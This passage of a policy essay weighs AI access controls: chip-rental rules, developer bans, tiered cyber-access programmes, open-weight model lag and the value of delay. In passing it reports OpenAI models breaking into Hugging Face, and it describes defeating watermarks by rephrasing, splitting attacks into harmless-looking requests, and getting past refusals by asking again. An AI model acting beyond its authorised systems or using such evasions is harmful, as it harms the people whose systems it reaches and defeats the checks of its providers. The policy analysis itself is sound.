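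The recommender exemption is harder to apply. Billing records show how many chips a customer uses but not what runs on them, so a data centre must either inspect the customer's work or trust the customer's description of it. Egan and Heim's scheme avoided that problem by relying only on the amount of computing.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), which uses the administration's official term for AI, presents all this as bringing rentals into line with the controls on shipping chips. The rule is milder than the blanket ban that Egan and Heim opposed, because smaller rentals need no licence and larger ones can get one. It also formally removes the AI Diffusion Rule, which the government never enforced, and with it the export category for model weights, as Morrison Foerster note. Renting chips to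 a Chinese company may now require an American licence, but the rule does not limit the company's use of a finished model.

### Bans by developers, and prosecution

AI companies can themselves restrict who uses their finished models. Anthropic's ownership ban of September 2025 works much like the Commerce Department's parent test, but it adds up owners' shares. If three Chinese companies each own 20% of a start-up in Singapore, companies from an unsupported region own 60% of it, and Anthropic will not serve it. The Commerce Department's test may not cover the same start-up, since none of the three is clearly its parent. If the three companies each own 16%, for a total of 48%, Anthropic can serve the start-up. It can also serve a start-up owned by a Chinese citizen rather than a Chinese company, because the ban is worded in terms of companies.

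A developer can introduce such a ban in a day, without a public comment period, and can close an account as soon as it discovers the true owner. The customer cannot apply for a licence or contest a mistake through a court-like process, but can turn to a competitor.

Prosecution works only if the police can find the culprit. Anderljung and Hazell describe two ways a provider could help trace a harmful text to the account that produced it. It could store everything its model writes and search the records when the police bring a warrant, although that costs money, threatens privacy and sometimes produces false matches. Or it could make the model slightly favour certain words, which leaves a pattern that a detector can find in a long enough passage without readers noticing it. A criminal might erase the pattern by having a second model rephrase the text.

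Customer checks make either method more useful, because they link an account to an identified person. They may also deter some people who would pass them. A would-be fraudster with a clean record and a genuine passport can open an account, but knows that the provider can tell the police whose it is.

### Innocent members and unlisted attackers

Critics object that category rules catch the wrong people. A rule based on where an organization is headquartered treats a Shenzhen hospital that wants to train a model to read X-rays the same as a weapons laboratory, but doesn't cover a criminal gang from an unlisted country.

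Supporters reply that even a well-meaning hospital poses a risk, because Chinese law can compel it to help the intelligence services. It could then have to lend out its access or hand over what it has made. Anthropic gave this legal risk as the reason for its own ban. The argument works better against giving the hospital a powerful general model than against letting it train a narrow one, since a government that seized an X-ray reader would gain only a tool for reading X-rays. Supporters can also point to the exceptions. The November rule would let the hospital rent up to about 760 H100s at a data centre in Finland without permission, and the data centre's supplier could apply for a licence covering more. The rule is only weeks old, so nobody yet knows how often officials will grant these licences.

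The strength of the reply depends on how much damage the excluded group would do. In the invented example of a million users, ten are attackers, the model raises each attacker's chance of success by ten percentage points, and each successful attack does $50 million of damage. A category ban that shut out 50,000 users, including two attackers, would prevent $10 million of expected harm. It would be worthwhile only if the model were worth less than about $200 to each of the 49,998 honest people excluded. That is much worse than the screening in the earlier example, which was worthwhile up to about $4,000 each.

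Now suppose the two work for a foreign intelligence service and each of their successful attacks would do $5 billion of damage. The ban then prevents $1 billion of expected harm and is worthwhile at a cost of up to about $20,000 each. Supporters of category rules mostly have this second case in mind, and critics mostly the first. In both cases, the provider still has to catch the eight attackers outside the category by checking users one at a time.

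## The case for access tiers that test both model and user

Checking users one at a time is slow and expensive, and it would be pointless for most of what people do with AI. Supporters of access tiers want to check users only for the abilities that warrant it. An access tier is a level of access to a model with its own permitted uses, user checks and monitoring. How much checking a tier needs depends on what the model can do, and users must pass the check to get access.

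In the earlier example, a filter on attack code was worth its cost only if the developer could identify and exempt 10,000 security testers. If vetting each tester cost $500, an invented figure, the total cost would rise to about $10 million. That is still well below the $40 million of harm prevented, as long as few attackers got through the vetting. Vetting all million users at the same price would cost $500 million, ten times the harm at stake.

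### Differential access

In *Asymmetry by Design*, Ee and colleagues (2025) developed this idea in detail for computer security. They complain that developers ask what harm an ability could do but seldom ask which defenders could safely use it. Withholding the ability from everyone does not keep it from a foreign intelligence service, which can build its own model, steal one or adapt an open one. Defenders then face attacks from tools they have never had, which Ee and colleagues call an "offensive overhang". They propose differential access instead, shaping access to a model so that defenders gain more from it than attackers do.

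A developer starts by measuring the model's skill. Ee and colleagues suggest using a scale from the UK AI Security Institute that runs from 0 (no skill) through 3 (a practitioner with three to ten years' experience) to 6 (a well-resourced state). They would rate a model by its highest score in any area, so a model with a 2 in one area and a 5 in another would be a 5. Safeguards can lower the effective level, but outsiders can raise it by connecting the model to the right tools, which sometimes lets it complete attacks it could not manage alone.

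The developer then sets a goal, such as reducing flaws in widely used free software. It ranks the defenders who could help by how securely each can handle the model and how much a successful attack on that defender would harm society. The developer uses the capability, goal and ranking to choose one of three approaches.

"Promote access" suits modest abilities, especially those that open models already have. The developer releases the model widely and may pay defenders to adopt it or help them do so. "Manage access" suits abilities of medium or higher risk, and it sorts users into tiers. In the paper's sample scheme, makers of operating systems and security products get a model with minimal safeguards that can run whole attacks automatically. Start-ups and independent researchers can use the model to write code that proves a flaw is exploitable, but not to plan a campaign against a named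 target. Everyone else gets the ordinary filtered model.

"Deny by default" is for models that would give a small gang the powers of a state, or would find software flaws so fast that quietly reporting them to the software's maker, the usual practice, would stop working. Only a few vetted defenders get access. Other organisations can still benefit under one proposed scheme, in which a government or developer keeps the model to itself and runs mock attacks for them. A water company, for example, would receive a list of its weaknesses without using the model.

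### From Glasswing to Daybreak

Project Glasswing closely resembles another of the schemes, a "rapid response force" of companies whose software everyone else relies on. *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) notes that the 2025 report suggested Apple, CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation as members, and all three became Glasswing partners. The reasoning is that when the people who maintain Linux fix a flaw, every hospital that runs Linux can install the fix, even without access to Mythos. Security professionals outside the partnership can apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which is meant for people whose legitimate work the ordinary filters block.

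OpenAI opened its own programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026 and let in more people. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described the programme's April expansion as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who gets the most sensitive abilities. In May, Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) reported tests suggesting that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was nearly as good as Mythos Preview at finding and exploiting flaws. OpenAI nevertheless offered GPT-5.5 to ordinary customers with standard safeguards, and a more permissive version to vetted defenders. The two companies set very different limits on access to models of similar strength, so a capability score evidently leaves a lot to the judgement of whoever applies it.

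On 10 August OpenAI divided its programme, by then part of a product line called Daybreak, into two tiers. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as analysing malware or responding to a break-in. Daybreak Red is for people who test systems by attacking them with permission. The tiers differ by more than their names suggest, because either a filter that OpenAI runs around the model or the model's own training to refuse can stop a request. Blue removes the filter but leaves most of the trained refusals in place.

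OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) gives figures for requests involving advanced attack techniques, such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol, then the company's flagship general model, completed 1.5% of them on an ordinary account and 2.0% with Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version trained for security work and available only with Red, completed 95.0%. Its predecessor completed 57.3%, which shows the harm in designing tiers badly, since researchers who had already passed the checks were still refused on more than two requests in five.

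The current rules, from OpenAI's help pages, show capability and identity working together.

| Model | Ordinary account | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the user's organisation also has Red | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
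| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, with separate approval |

In August, Blue loosened the safeguards on OpenAI's best general model. It no longer does, because the models have become more dangerous. OpenAI tested Astra in August and delayed its release after concluding that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability, the level above High in its Preparedness Framework. When Astra came out in September, OpenAI made some of its hacking abilities less available than others, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). A user with the same credentials as before now needed a higher tier to get the fullest help from the best model.

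### GPT-6 Cyber

OpenAI released its strongest security model, GPT-6 Cyber, on 5 November 2026. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reported that only a small number of approved customers could use it at first, because of concern that it could greatly strengthen attacks in the wrong hands. An organisation has to qualify for Daybreak Red and then get a second approval for this model. OpenAI plans to extend access to all Daybreak Red customers.

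OpenAI's results, relayed in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026), explain the caution. Given known flaws in Linux, GPT-6 Cyber reproduced 1,724 of them and turned 948 into working exploits, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol using the same research tools. On ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can exploit a flaw that the testers point out, GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5%, against 32.1% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. It also found 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla, the browser's maker, rated as high severity. According to Johnson's *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance* (2026), the owners of the affected software have patched the flaws OpenAI reported.

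In return, customers have to accept closer control. Staff must sign in through their employer's central login system, and by default, requests from the customer's software must come from internet addresses that OpenAI has approved. Johnson reports that the model also checks in with OpenAI more often when a user asks for something high-risk. OpenAI watches for signs that either the user or the model is breaking its rules. It monitors the model in response to the summer's break-ins. OpenAI also trained GPT-6 Cyber partly on a simulation of the Hugging Face incident, to teach it to leave alone any system outside its instructions.

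### One applicant's way through the tiers

Suppose a regional hospital hires a security contractor, who runs a three-person firm, to test the website where patients see their records. She can start with an ordinary OpenAI account, since the standard safeguards allow her to review the site's code for mistakes and work out how an attacker might approach it.

On the second day she finds malicious software on a hospital server and wants help taking it apart, a task that falls under Daybreak Blue. She can apply as an individual if she is at least 18 and has a paid plan. OpenAI requires her to set up two secure ways of signing in, including a physical security key that she plugs into or taps on her device, and she can no longer sign in with her password. She then proves her identity and waits for a decision, and her application may still be rejected.

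Next she suspects that a stranger could get past the website's login page, and wants a working exploit to convince the hospital's managers. Blue is unlikely to help, judging by the 2% completion rate. Red does not take individual applications, so her firm has to apply. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, an outside company, Persona, checks the business, and then OpenAI reviews whether the firm is suitable.

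OpenAI permits tests on other people's systems if the owner has explicitly authorised them, as the hospital has. But it limits Daybreak to a customer's internal work and excludes "externally offered security services", which are what her firm sells. She could try the separate partner programme for companies that serve outside clients. Or the hospital could apply and add her to its own account, if OpenAI accepts a contractor as part of the hospital's team. GPT-6 Cyber would require another approval, and a three-person firm is unlikely to get early access.

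Under Glasswing, she and the hospital would probably get nothing directly, although both would benefit from the partners' fixes. She would do better under the sample tiers in *Asymmetry by Design*, which place security researchers in the middle tier, where she could get her exploit.

A dishonest contractor with a clean record might pass the same checks. OpenAI would then have to notice from her requests that she was attacking a hospital that had not hired her.

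### The precedent of DNA synthesis

Companies that make DNA to order have for years checked both the sequence and the customer. Software first compares each sequence with the genes of dangerous viruses, bacteria and toxins. Most orders match nothing worrying and need only routine customer checks. If part of an order matches Ebola, say, staff ask where the customer works, what the experiment is for and whether the institution vouches for it. A vaccine laboratory can get its gene after answering these questions, but someone with no institution behind them who orders to a flat should not.

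This screening tests capability first and the actor second, and most customers never reach the second test. The US health department recommended it in voluntary guidance in 2010. A 2024 White House framework would have gone further, requiring federally funded researchers to buy only from companies that screen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace that framework within 90 days, but the deadline passed without a new version. The screening is therefore a much stronger precedent for how to design access tiers than for how to require them by law.

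Two-step DNA screening also has a known weakness, which is that nobody carries out the second test if the first misses the danger. Edison, Toner and Esvelt (2024), working with the FBI's approval, disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus and ordered them from 38 suppliers, 36 of which sent them. An attacker can do something similar with an AI model by splitting an attack into requests that each look harmless. The AI company has an advantage over DNA suppliers because it can look back over everything an account has asked for. But requests are harder to judge than genes, since a request to get past a login page may be legitimate, while a gene either matches the Ebola virus or does not.

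The same approach is possible for AI models with biological knowledge. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models as High risk for biology and chemistry as well as for hacking, but Daybreak relaxes only the safeguards on security work. OpenAI's August 2025 system card for GPT-5 had described a biological counterpart, a special access programme for vetted life-science institutions. Members would get detailed answers on topics with both peaceful and harmful uses, but the model would still refuse to help with weapons.

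Ee and Kraprayoon expect managed access to matter more in biology and other fields as abilities grow, though at different speeds. The case for it is probably weaker in those fields than in computer security. A software company can sometimes fix a flaw within days of learning about it, so a short head start is very valuable. A vaccine takes far longer to develop and test, and it cannot be distributed to everyone as quickly as a software patch.

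### Who decides and who gets left out

The strongest complaint about these programmes is that private companies decide who gets an advantage. A security firm with access to GPT-6 Cyber can find flaws for its clients that a rival without it will miss. OpenAI says that a contract or purchase does not guarantee a place, so places do not simply go to the highest bidder. But one of its criteria is the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which a large, well-known firm can demonstrate more easily than a new one. Ee and colleagues themselves warn that badly designed tiers could widen the gap between rich and poor defenders and lead to lawsuits.

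Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, would take the choice away from developers. They propose three tiers, for learning, exploration and frontier work, defined by national AI safety institutes or a standards body. An institute would consider what a system can do, how independently it acts, how serious mistakes in its field would be, and what it is for. It would then place the system in the highest tier that any of these factors indicated, so a company could not get lighter treatment by labelling a powerful model educational. Anyone could use bottom-tier systems anonymously, but only vetted organisations could use top-tier systems, and their use would be fully recorded.

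Letting a public body decide who gets access would make the decision more accountable in principle, but the American government's plan for "trusted partners" shows that officials can be as opaque as companies. Published criteria and a way to appeal would help no matter who runs the tiers. Public bodies are also slow, and a developer that has just found thousands of unpatched flaws has good reason to alert software makers immediately.

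A second group of critics worries about hospitals, water companies and ports, which run important systems with few security staff. Ee and Kraprayoon share the worry, although they helped design this kind of access. They note that Glasswing's first members were mostly large American firms, while the digital infrastructure the world depends on is spread over many countries. OpenAI has proposed extending its programme to allied democracies over time, and it has also offered defenders $1 billion in credits, according to its *Daybreak*.

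Credits cover the cost of using the model, but a hospital also needs someone who can tell a real flaw from a false alarm and install the fix without shutting down the intensive care unit. So Ee and Kraprayoon want governments to pay for tools that such places can use, and for engineers to install them. They cite UPGRADE, an American health research programme that is spending more than $40 million to find and patch flaws in hospital equipment and networks. They argue that without this kind of work, defenders will waste the head start that restricted access gives them (part of the "adaptation buffer" before a dangerous ability spreads).

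Admitting more defenders makes a third problem worse, because access could leak from any of the organisations admitted. If each has a 0.1% chance a year of a thief getting usable access, the chance of at least one leak in a year is about 5% with 50 organisations and about 63% with 1,000. Security keys and approved internet addresses target this risk directly. If they cut each organisation's risk to a tenth, the chance of a leak among 1,000 organisations falls to about 10%. They do little to stop a corrupt employee, who has the key and works from an approved address. But a leaked account is much less serious than a leaked model, because OpenAI can close the account as soon as it notices the leak.

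A service that runs mock attacks on behalf of small organisations avoids much of the conflict between these two objections, because a hospital gets the benefit without holding a login worth stealing. The service would still need enough staff to reach thousands of hospitals, and its records of their weaknesses would be very attractive to attackers.

Users of the existing programmes already face a version of that last problem. To catch misuse, the provider has to look at security work that may reveal a client's unpatched flaws or the tester's own methods. In late October OpenAI told Daybreak Blue members that it would use data from sessions on personal accounts to improve its models, even if they had opted out of sharing. Johnson reports that many were angry because they feared they would be training a competitor. OpenAI's safety lead, Fouad Matin, said that members could still opt out of training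 and that the company would use the data only to prevent abuse.

That line is reasonable, though customers mostly have to trust OpenAI's account of where it falls. An organisation can ask OpenAI not to retain its data, but approval for Daybreak does not include this, and OpenAI generally requires an additional safety-processing arrangement for software projects whose data it does not retain. The hospital in the example would have to decide whether the contractor's exploit is worth letting another company see how to break into its patient records.

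## The case that restrictions only buy time

Access tiers protect a hospital only while attackers cannot get a comparable model elsewhere. In August 2026, four months after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that people can download without applying to Anthropic or OpenAI. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) examined it for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* and concluded that, like Mythos, it can build complete attacks unaided.

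Some researchers had long argued that restrictions on access would eventually stop working. In their view, a restriction is worth having for the months of delay it provides, and governments should plan for when it fails.

### Fixed and frontier targets

*Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, a 2025 article by the policy researcher Helen Toner, distinguishes two targets for regulation. A frontier target is whatever systems are most advanced at the time, such as the global top ten in China's draft rule. A fixed-capability target is a set level of ability, such as being able to help a novice attack a power grid. Frontier models keep getting more expensive to train, so regulators have only a few companies to watch. But once one developer reaches a given level, the cost of reaching it again falls quickly.

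Misuse becomes possible at a fixed level of capability. A model that can help someone make smallpox in a garage is no less dangerous because better models exist. Toner compares this to an imaginary world in which the amount of uranium needed for a bomb keeps shrinking. Inspectors would begin with enrichment plants and end up investigating anyone with a large plot of land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Controls would become more invasive and less effective every year.

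The same thing can happen to a compute threshold. Suppose training a model with a certain ability takes 10^26 operations today, and the requirement falls threefold a year. With the chip from the earlier cloud example, the first developer needs about 20,000 chips for five months. Six years later, 100 of the same chips could do it in 40 days. Regulators could lower the threshold and monitor every university and start-up that rents 100 chips, or keep it where it is and miss most of the models with that ability.

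The EU's threshold of 10^25 operations already has this problem. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took about twice the threshold. DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese open-weight model released in December 2025, took less than half the threshold. It still scores higher than GPT-4 on Epoch's index of general ability, 146 to 126. The European Commission can designate a model below the threshold, but only after someone notices the model.

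### The nonproliferation strategy

Toner was answering Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who had proposed a nonproliferation strategy. People who worry about misuse often reason that AI will make terrible attacks much easier, that some terrorists will certainly try, and that a single success could kill millions. They conclude that because society cannot reliably stop such attacks, it must keep the models away from would-be attackers.

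As Toner describes it, the strategy has three parts. Compute security means tracking advanced chips to keep them out of the wrong hands. Information security means restricting access to the weights of any model that people could seriously misuse. AI safeguards make a model less likely to help with an attack. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang address rivalry between great powers separately. These three measures have no end date and are meant only to keep dangerous AI from malicious people.

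Although Toner accepts the worries, she rejects the conclusion and would still use some of the same tools against frontier targets. Export controls cannot stop someone from connecting eight chips in a basement, but they can limit who builds a cluster of several hundred thousand.

She also suspects the disagreement is partly about words. When she presses other advocates of nonproliferation, many turn out to want open releases delayed by a year or two, which she supports. They are often at least as worried about AI systems escaping human control, a danger her argument does not cover.

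### How far behind open models are

In June 2026, Ee and Kraprayoon estimated from past trends that open-weight models were about eight months behind the frontier. In July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the gap in hacking ability in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It tested GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, on 70 short hacking tasks and some simulated company networks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 did as well as the best models released four months before it. On a 32-step network attack, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model nearly seven months older. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

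The latest estimate, in Alexander Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Epoch AI, October), places GLM-5.3 where the best closed models stood six to seven months earlier. Counting back from August gives January or February, before Anthropic had announced Mythos, so the estimate does not quite fit Anthropic's finding that GLM-5.3 resembles Mythos. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has a reason to stress the danger. But the two findings could both be right, because an index combines many tests and a model can match Mythos on some while trailing on others. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports that on one test GLM-5.3 built exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56.

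The size of the gap depends a lot on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks of various abilities and finds that open models lag by four to six months on those with public questions, but by eight to ten months on those with private ones. One likely reason is that developers can train for questions they have seen. For hacking, half a year is a reasonable working estimate, give or take a couple of months.

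New abilities also tend to be unreliable at first. When the American standards agency NIST (2026) tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, the model finished the 32-step attack in one of ten attempts. The two best closed models finished it in six and seven out of ten. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a real bank would be harder to attack.

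### Copying, theft and falling costs

Open developers may be catching up partly through distillation, a form of copying in which a developer asks a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. Researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was distilled from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). The researchers have not proved this, and Z.ai did not respond to Axios.

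A White House memorandum of April 2026 played down distilled copies on the grounds that they do not reproduce the original model's full performance. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replies that this was true until a few months earlier but no longer always is, citing GLM-5.1's hacking ability. Ee and Kraprayoon call distillation "profoundly difficult to stop". The questions used to copy a model can look like anyone else's, and may come through fraudulent accounts. Still, distillation requires access to the model's answers, so keeping a model off general sale probably slows it.

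Theft is faster, because anyone who steals the weights has the frontier model itself. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) warn that models can leak or be stolen even if a developer tries to secure the weights, and that anyone who has the weights can cheaply remove some safeguards. They give the example of Meta's Llama model, which leaked onto the internet a week after Meta began sharing it with researchers on request. A similar leak from a restricted programme would end its head start at once, however far behind the open developers were.

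As the cost of training falls, more developers can afford to build a dangerous model. Bernardi and colleagues report that the computing needed to train GPT-3 in 2020 cost at least $4.6 million, and that two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained models with more computation than GPT-3.

The cost of running a model determines how many attacks someone can afford once they have it. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of running a model to reach a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found a fall of five to ten times a year. Costs also fell in AISI's hacking tests. On tasks that both models always solved, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 a task at advertised prices, and the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro, released five months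 later, cost $0.28.

Toner's argument depends on the cost of training, which is falling more slowly than the 13-fold figure suggests. But if one capable developer publishes its model's weights, attackers can skip training and pay only to run the model, and that cost is falling fastest.

### What a month of delay is worth

Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between the first demonstration of a dangerous ability and its wide availability. Delaying open releases lengthens this buffer, and so does a good forecast, because defenders can start work before the ability arrives. In early 2025 OpenAI reported that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats, and Toner concluded that the buffer for that ability had already begun.

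This example uses invented numbers to illustrate the value of a delay. Suppose a closed model can break into a system that 10,000 hospitals use, and an open model will match it in six months. Engineers start at once and fix 1,000 hospitals a month, so they need ten months. When the open model comes out, 4,000 hospitals are still exposed. That number falls steadily to zero over the next four months, so it averages 2,000. If each exposed hospital has a 1% chance of being attacked each month, and an attack costs $10 million, the expected damage is 2,000 × 4 × 1% × $10 million, or $800 million.

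| Open model arrives after | Hospitals still exposed | Expected damage | Saved by the last month of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 4,000 | $800 million | – |
| 7 months | 3,000 | $450 million | $350 million |
| 8 months | 2,000 | $200 million | $250 million |
| 9 months | 1,000 | $50 million | $150 million |
| 10 months | 0 | $0 | $50 million |

If waiting costs the open model's honest users $100 million a month, three months of delay are worth having and a fourth is not.

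Faster repairs can prevent almost as much damage as delay. If the engineers fix 1,250 hospitals a month, they finish in eight months, and an open model that arrives after six months does $250 million of damage. That saves $550 million, compared with $600 million from two months of delay. If nobody starts work until the open model arrives, the damage is $5 billion however long the delay.

Ee and Kraprayoon compare that last case to China's handling of Covid-19. Lockdowns kept the virus out for about two years, but many vulnerable old people were still unvaccinated when the policy ended, and a wave of deaths followed.

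### Filling the buffer

Defending against hacking mainly involves finding software flaws and fixing them, and finding them has become the easy part. Because a careless fix can do damage, software makers test a patch before shipping it, and a hospital tests it again before installing it. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted airports around the world.

Attackers can use the time between a security fix being published and reaching users. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave the AI model GLM-5.3 fixes that Mozilla had published for its Firefox browser but not yet sent to users. The model worked out the flaws from the fixes and built web pages that could read files on a visitor's computer. It succeeded against all six versions of Firefox released between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack cost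 about $1,000, and the quickest was ready within 12 hours. Setting up the experiments cost far more, and similar attacks on Google's Chrome failed.

Publishing a fix early may help attackers target everyone who has not installed it. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship, then shipping them faster. Firefox and Chrome now update weekly, which may still be too slow.

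Engineers cannot fix everything at once, so Ee and Kraprayoon suggest two ways to choose where to start. One is to work through companies that already protect many customers, such as cloud providers. The other is to start with facilities where a failure would do the most harm and take the longest to repair, such as water plants.

Bernardi and colleagues sort such measures by when they take effect. Some make an attack harder to attempt, some make it less likely to succeed, and some limit the damage afterwards. In biology, Toner's examples include screening DNA orders, monitoring for outbreaks, stockpiling protective equipment and developing vaccines that work against many strains. She offers them as a sketch, since she is not a biosecurity expert, and does not say how long any would take.

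Ee and Kraprayoon want governments to pay for such work because security companies have little reason to build products for small, scattered customers such as local utilities, and training new specialists takes years. Governments could fund research and promise to buy defensive tools that meet a set standard, which would give companies a reason to develop them. Banks and pension funds might contribute too, because they depend on the same free software as everyone else. In the hospital example, the extra engineers would be worth hiring for up to $550 million, but no single hospital would gain enough to hire them.

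### Replies from supporters of restriction

Supporters of restriction can accept all this and still argue that a short delay is decisive. Anthropic's partners found more than ten thousand serious flaws in the months before GLM-5.3 came out. Blanco relays the AI researcher Nathan Lambert's view that by 6 October, over a month after Z.ai published the model's weights, nobody had publicly tied a serious attack to it. That could mean defenders used their time well or that Anthropic exaggerated the threat. It is weak evidence for either, because a month is short and attackers rarely announce which tools they used.

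A second reply is that defenders with the best model can stay ahead of attackers with last year's. Toner thinks this works in some cases, but only if defenders can use the better model. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate because the safeguards on American models blocked the work, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai makes the same case for smaller security teams that cannot get Mythos. A critic quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* answers that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital cannot. Both points seem right, and together they favour giving vetted defenders early access over withholding a model from everyone or publishing it.

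The hardest cases for Toner are harms with no quick defence. If broad vaccines are ten years away and an open model that can help design a pathogen is one year away, no realistic buffer is long enough. She concedes that the buffer may prove too short, and that she doesn't like society's chances if several such threats arrive within a few years. Her argument that permanent control will fail still applies to biology, but a delay is worth more there than in hacking. In the hospital example, each extra month saved less than the one before because fewer hospitals remained exposed. Where defences improve slowly, almost everyone is still exposed, so each extra month prevents nearly as much harm as the one before. If an undefended world faced a 1% yearly risk of an attack that killed a million people, each month of delay would save about 830 lives on average.

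### Which rules stop working first

Customer checks are the first restriction to lose their effect. If a company's models are no stronger than an open model, anyone the company turns away can download the open model instead. The checks still matter for stronger models, such as GPT-6 Cyber, until an open model catches up.

Safeguards inside the model last slightly longer, because training a model to refuse leaves some resistance in the weights, though not much. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, and the testers got past this by asking again. Ament and colleagues described their attacks on Firefox as a security exercise, and no company hosting GLM-5.3 stopped them.

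A capability rule that applies before release remains fully effective for the next model, but only for developers within its jurisdiction. Even a perfect American rule would not have stopped Z.ai from publishing GLM-5.3.

Customer checks at cloud companies can stay useful longer than checks at AI developers, because most people don't own enough computing power to run the largest open models. In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated that frontier performance reaches consumer hardware within a year. After that, an attacker can run a model that capable at home, where no company sees the requests.

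## What the Pentagon learned from planning without a named enemy

Hospitals have to prepare for attackers without knowing who they will be. American defence planners have faced a similar problem since the Soviet Union collapsed. During the Cold War they used threat-based planning, sizing and designing armed forces to fight specific wars against named adversaries. In 2001 the Department of Defense announced a switch to capabilities-based planning, which means designing forces against the ways any adversary might fight. By 2018 the department was naming adversaries again. Its experience gives us some evidence about whether preparing for capabilities works when the adversary is unknown.

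### From one enemy to two

For four decades from 1961, planners designed American forces around the largest threat they could foresee. They wrote one or two detailed scenarios that fixed the enemy, the days of warning and the forces on each side, and bought what they needed to win. The RAND analyst Paul Davis, in *Analytic Architecture for Capabilities-Based Planning, Mission-System Analysis, and Transformation* (2002), called this a trick that served reasonably well. Defence secretaries knew real wars would differ from the scenarios, but the Soviet Union was a threat on land, at sea, in the air and in space, so a force that could fight it could do most other things too.

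Having a real enemy also made planning concrete. In 1981 the US Army introduced AirLand Battle, a concept for fighting the Soviet army in central Europe, based on close study of the terrain and of how Soviet forces fought and supplied themselves. A 2015 essay in USNI News credits AirLand Battle with producing the force that defeated Iraq in 1991. That success supports both sides of the argument, because planning against a specific enemy produced an excellent force, but the force succeeded against a different enemy and in a desert instead of central Europe.

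Some of what the Americans used in 1991 came from planning that didn't depend on a named enemy. In 1979 Davis was lead author of a Pentagon study of possible wars in the Persian Gulf. His team used an Iraqi invasion of Kuwait as an example, but mainly wanted forces that could reach the Gulf quickly whatever happened there. The study led to ships loaded with equipment in advance, and to the task force that became US Central Command. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, planners changed the example to the defence of Iran. Nobody mentioned Iraq at Dick Cheney's Senate confirmation hearing as Secretary of Defense in March 1989, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Threats or Capabilities?* (2009). Iraq invaded Kuwait 17 months later, and the ships and the command were ready. Davis was describing his own work, but it is a good example of preparation that was useful even though the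 forecast was wrong.

The 1993 Bottom-Up Review, under Defense Secretary Les Aspin, based military planning on two nearly simultaneous regional wars instead of the Soviet threat. Planners soon took these to mean wars with Iraq and North Korea. Aspin had rejected as too abstract an earlier suggestion to plan for two unnamed wars, one in the east and one in the west. The Congressional Research Service's *Quadrennial Defense Review 2010* concludes that the Bottom-Up Review mainly provided a reason to keep a smaller version of the Cold War force.

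Iraq and North Korea were also unusual opponents. *Transforming Defense* (Lamb, Bunn and colleagues, 2005) relays the critics' point that the United States would fight in Korea alongside more than 20 well-equipped South Korean divisions, and in the Gulf from bases it had spent years building. It could expect neither advantage in most other places. An independent panel warned in 1997 that the two-war requirement might have become a way to justify existing forces.

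### The 2001 review

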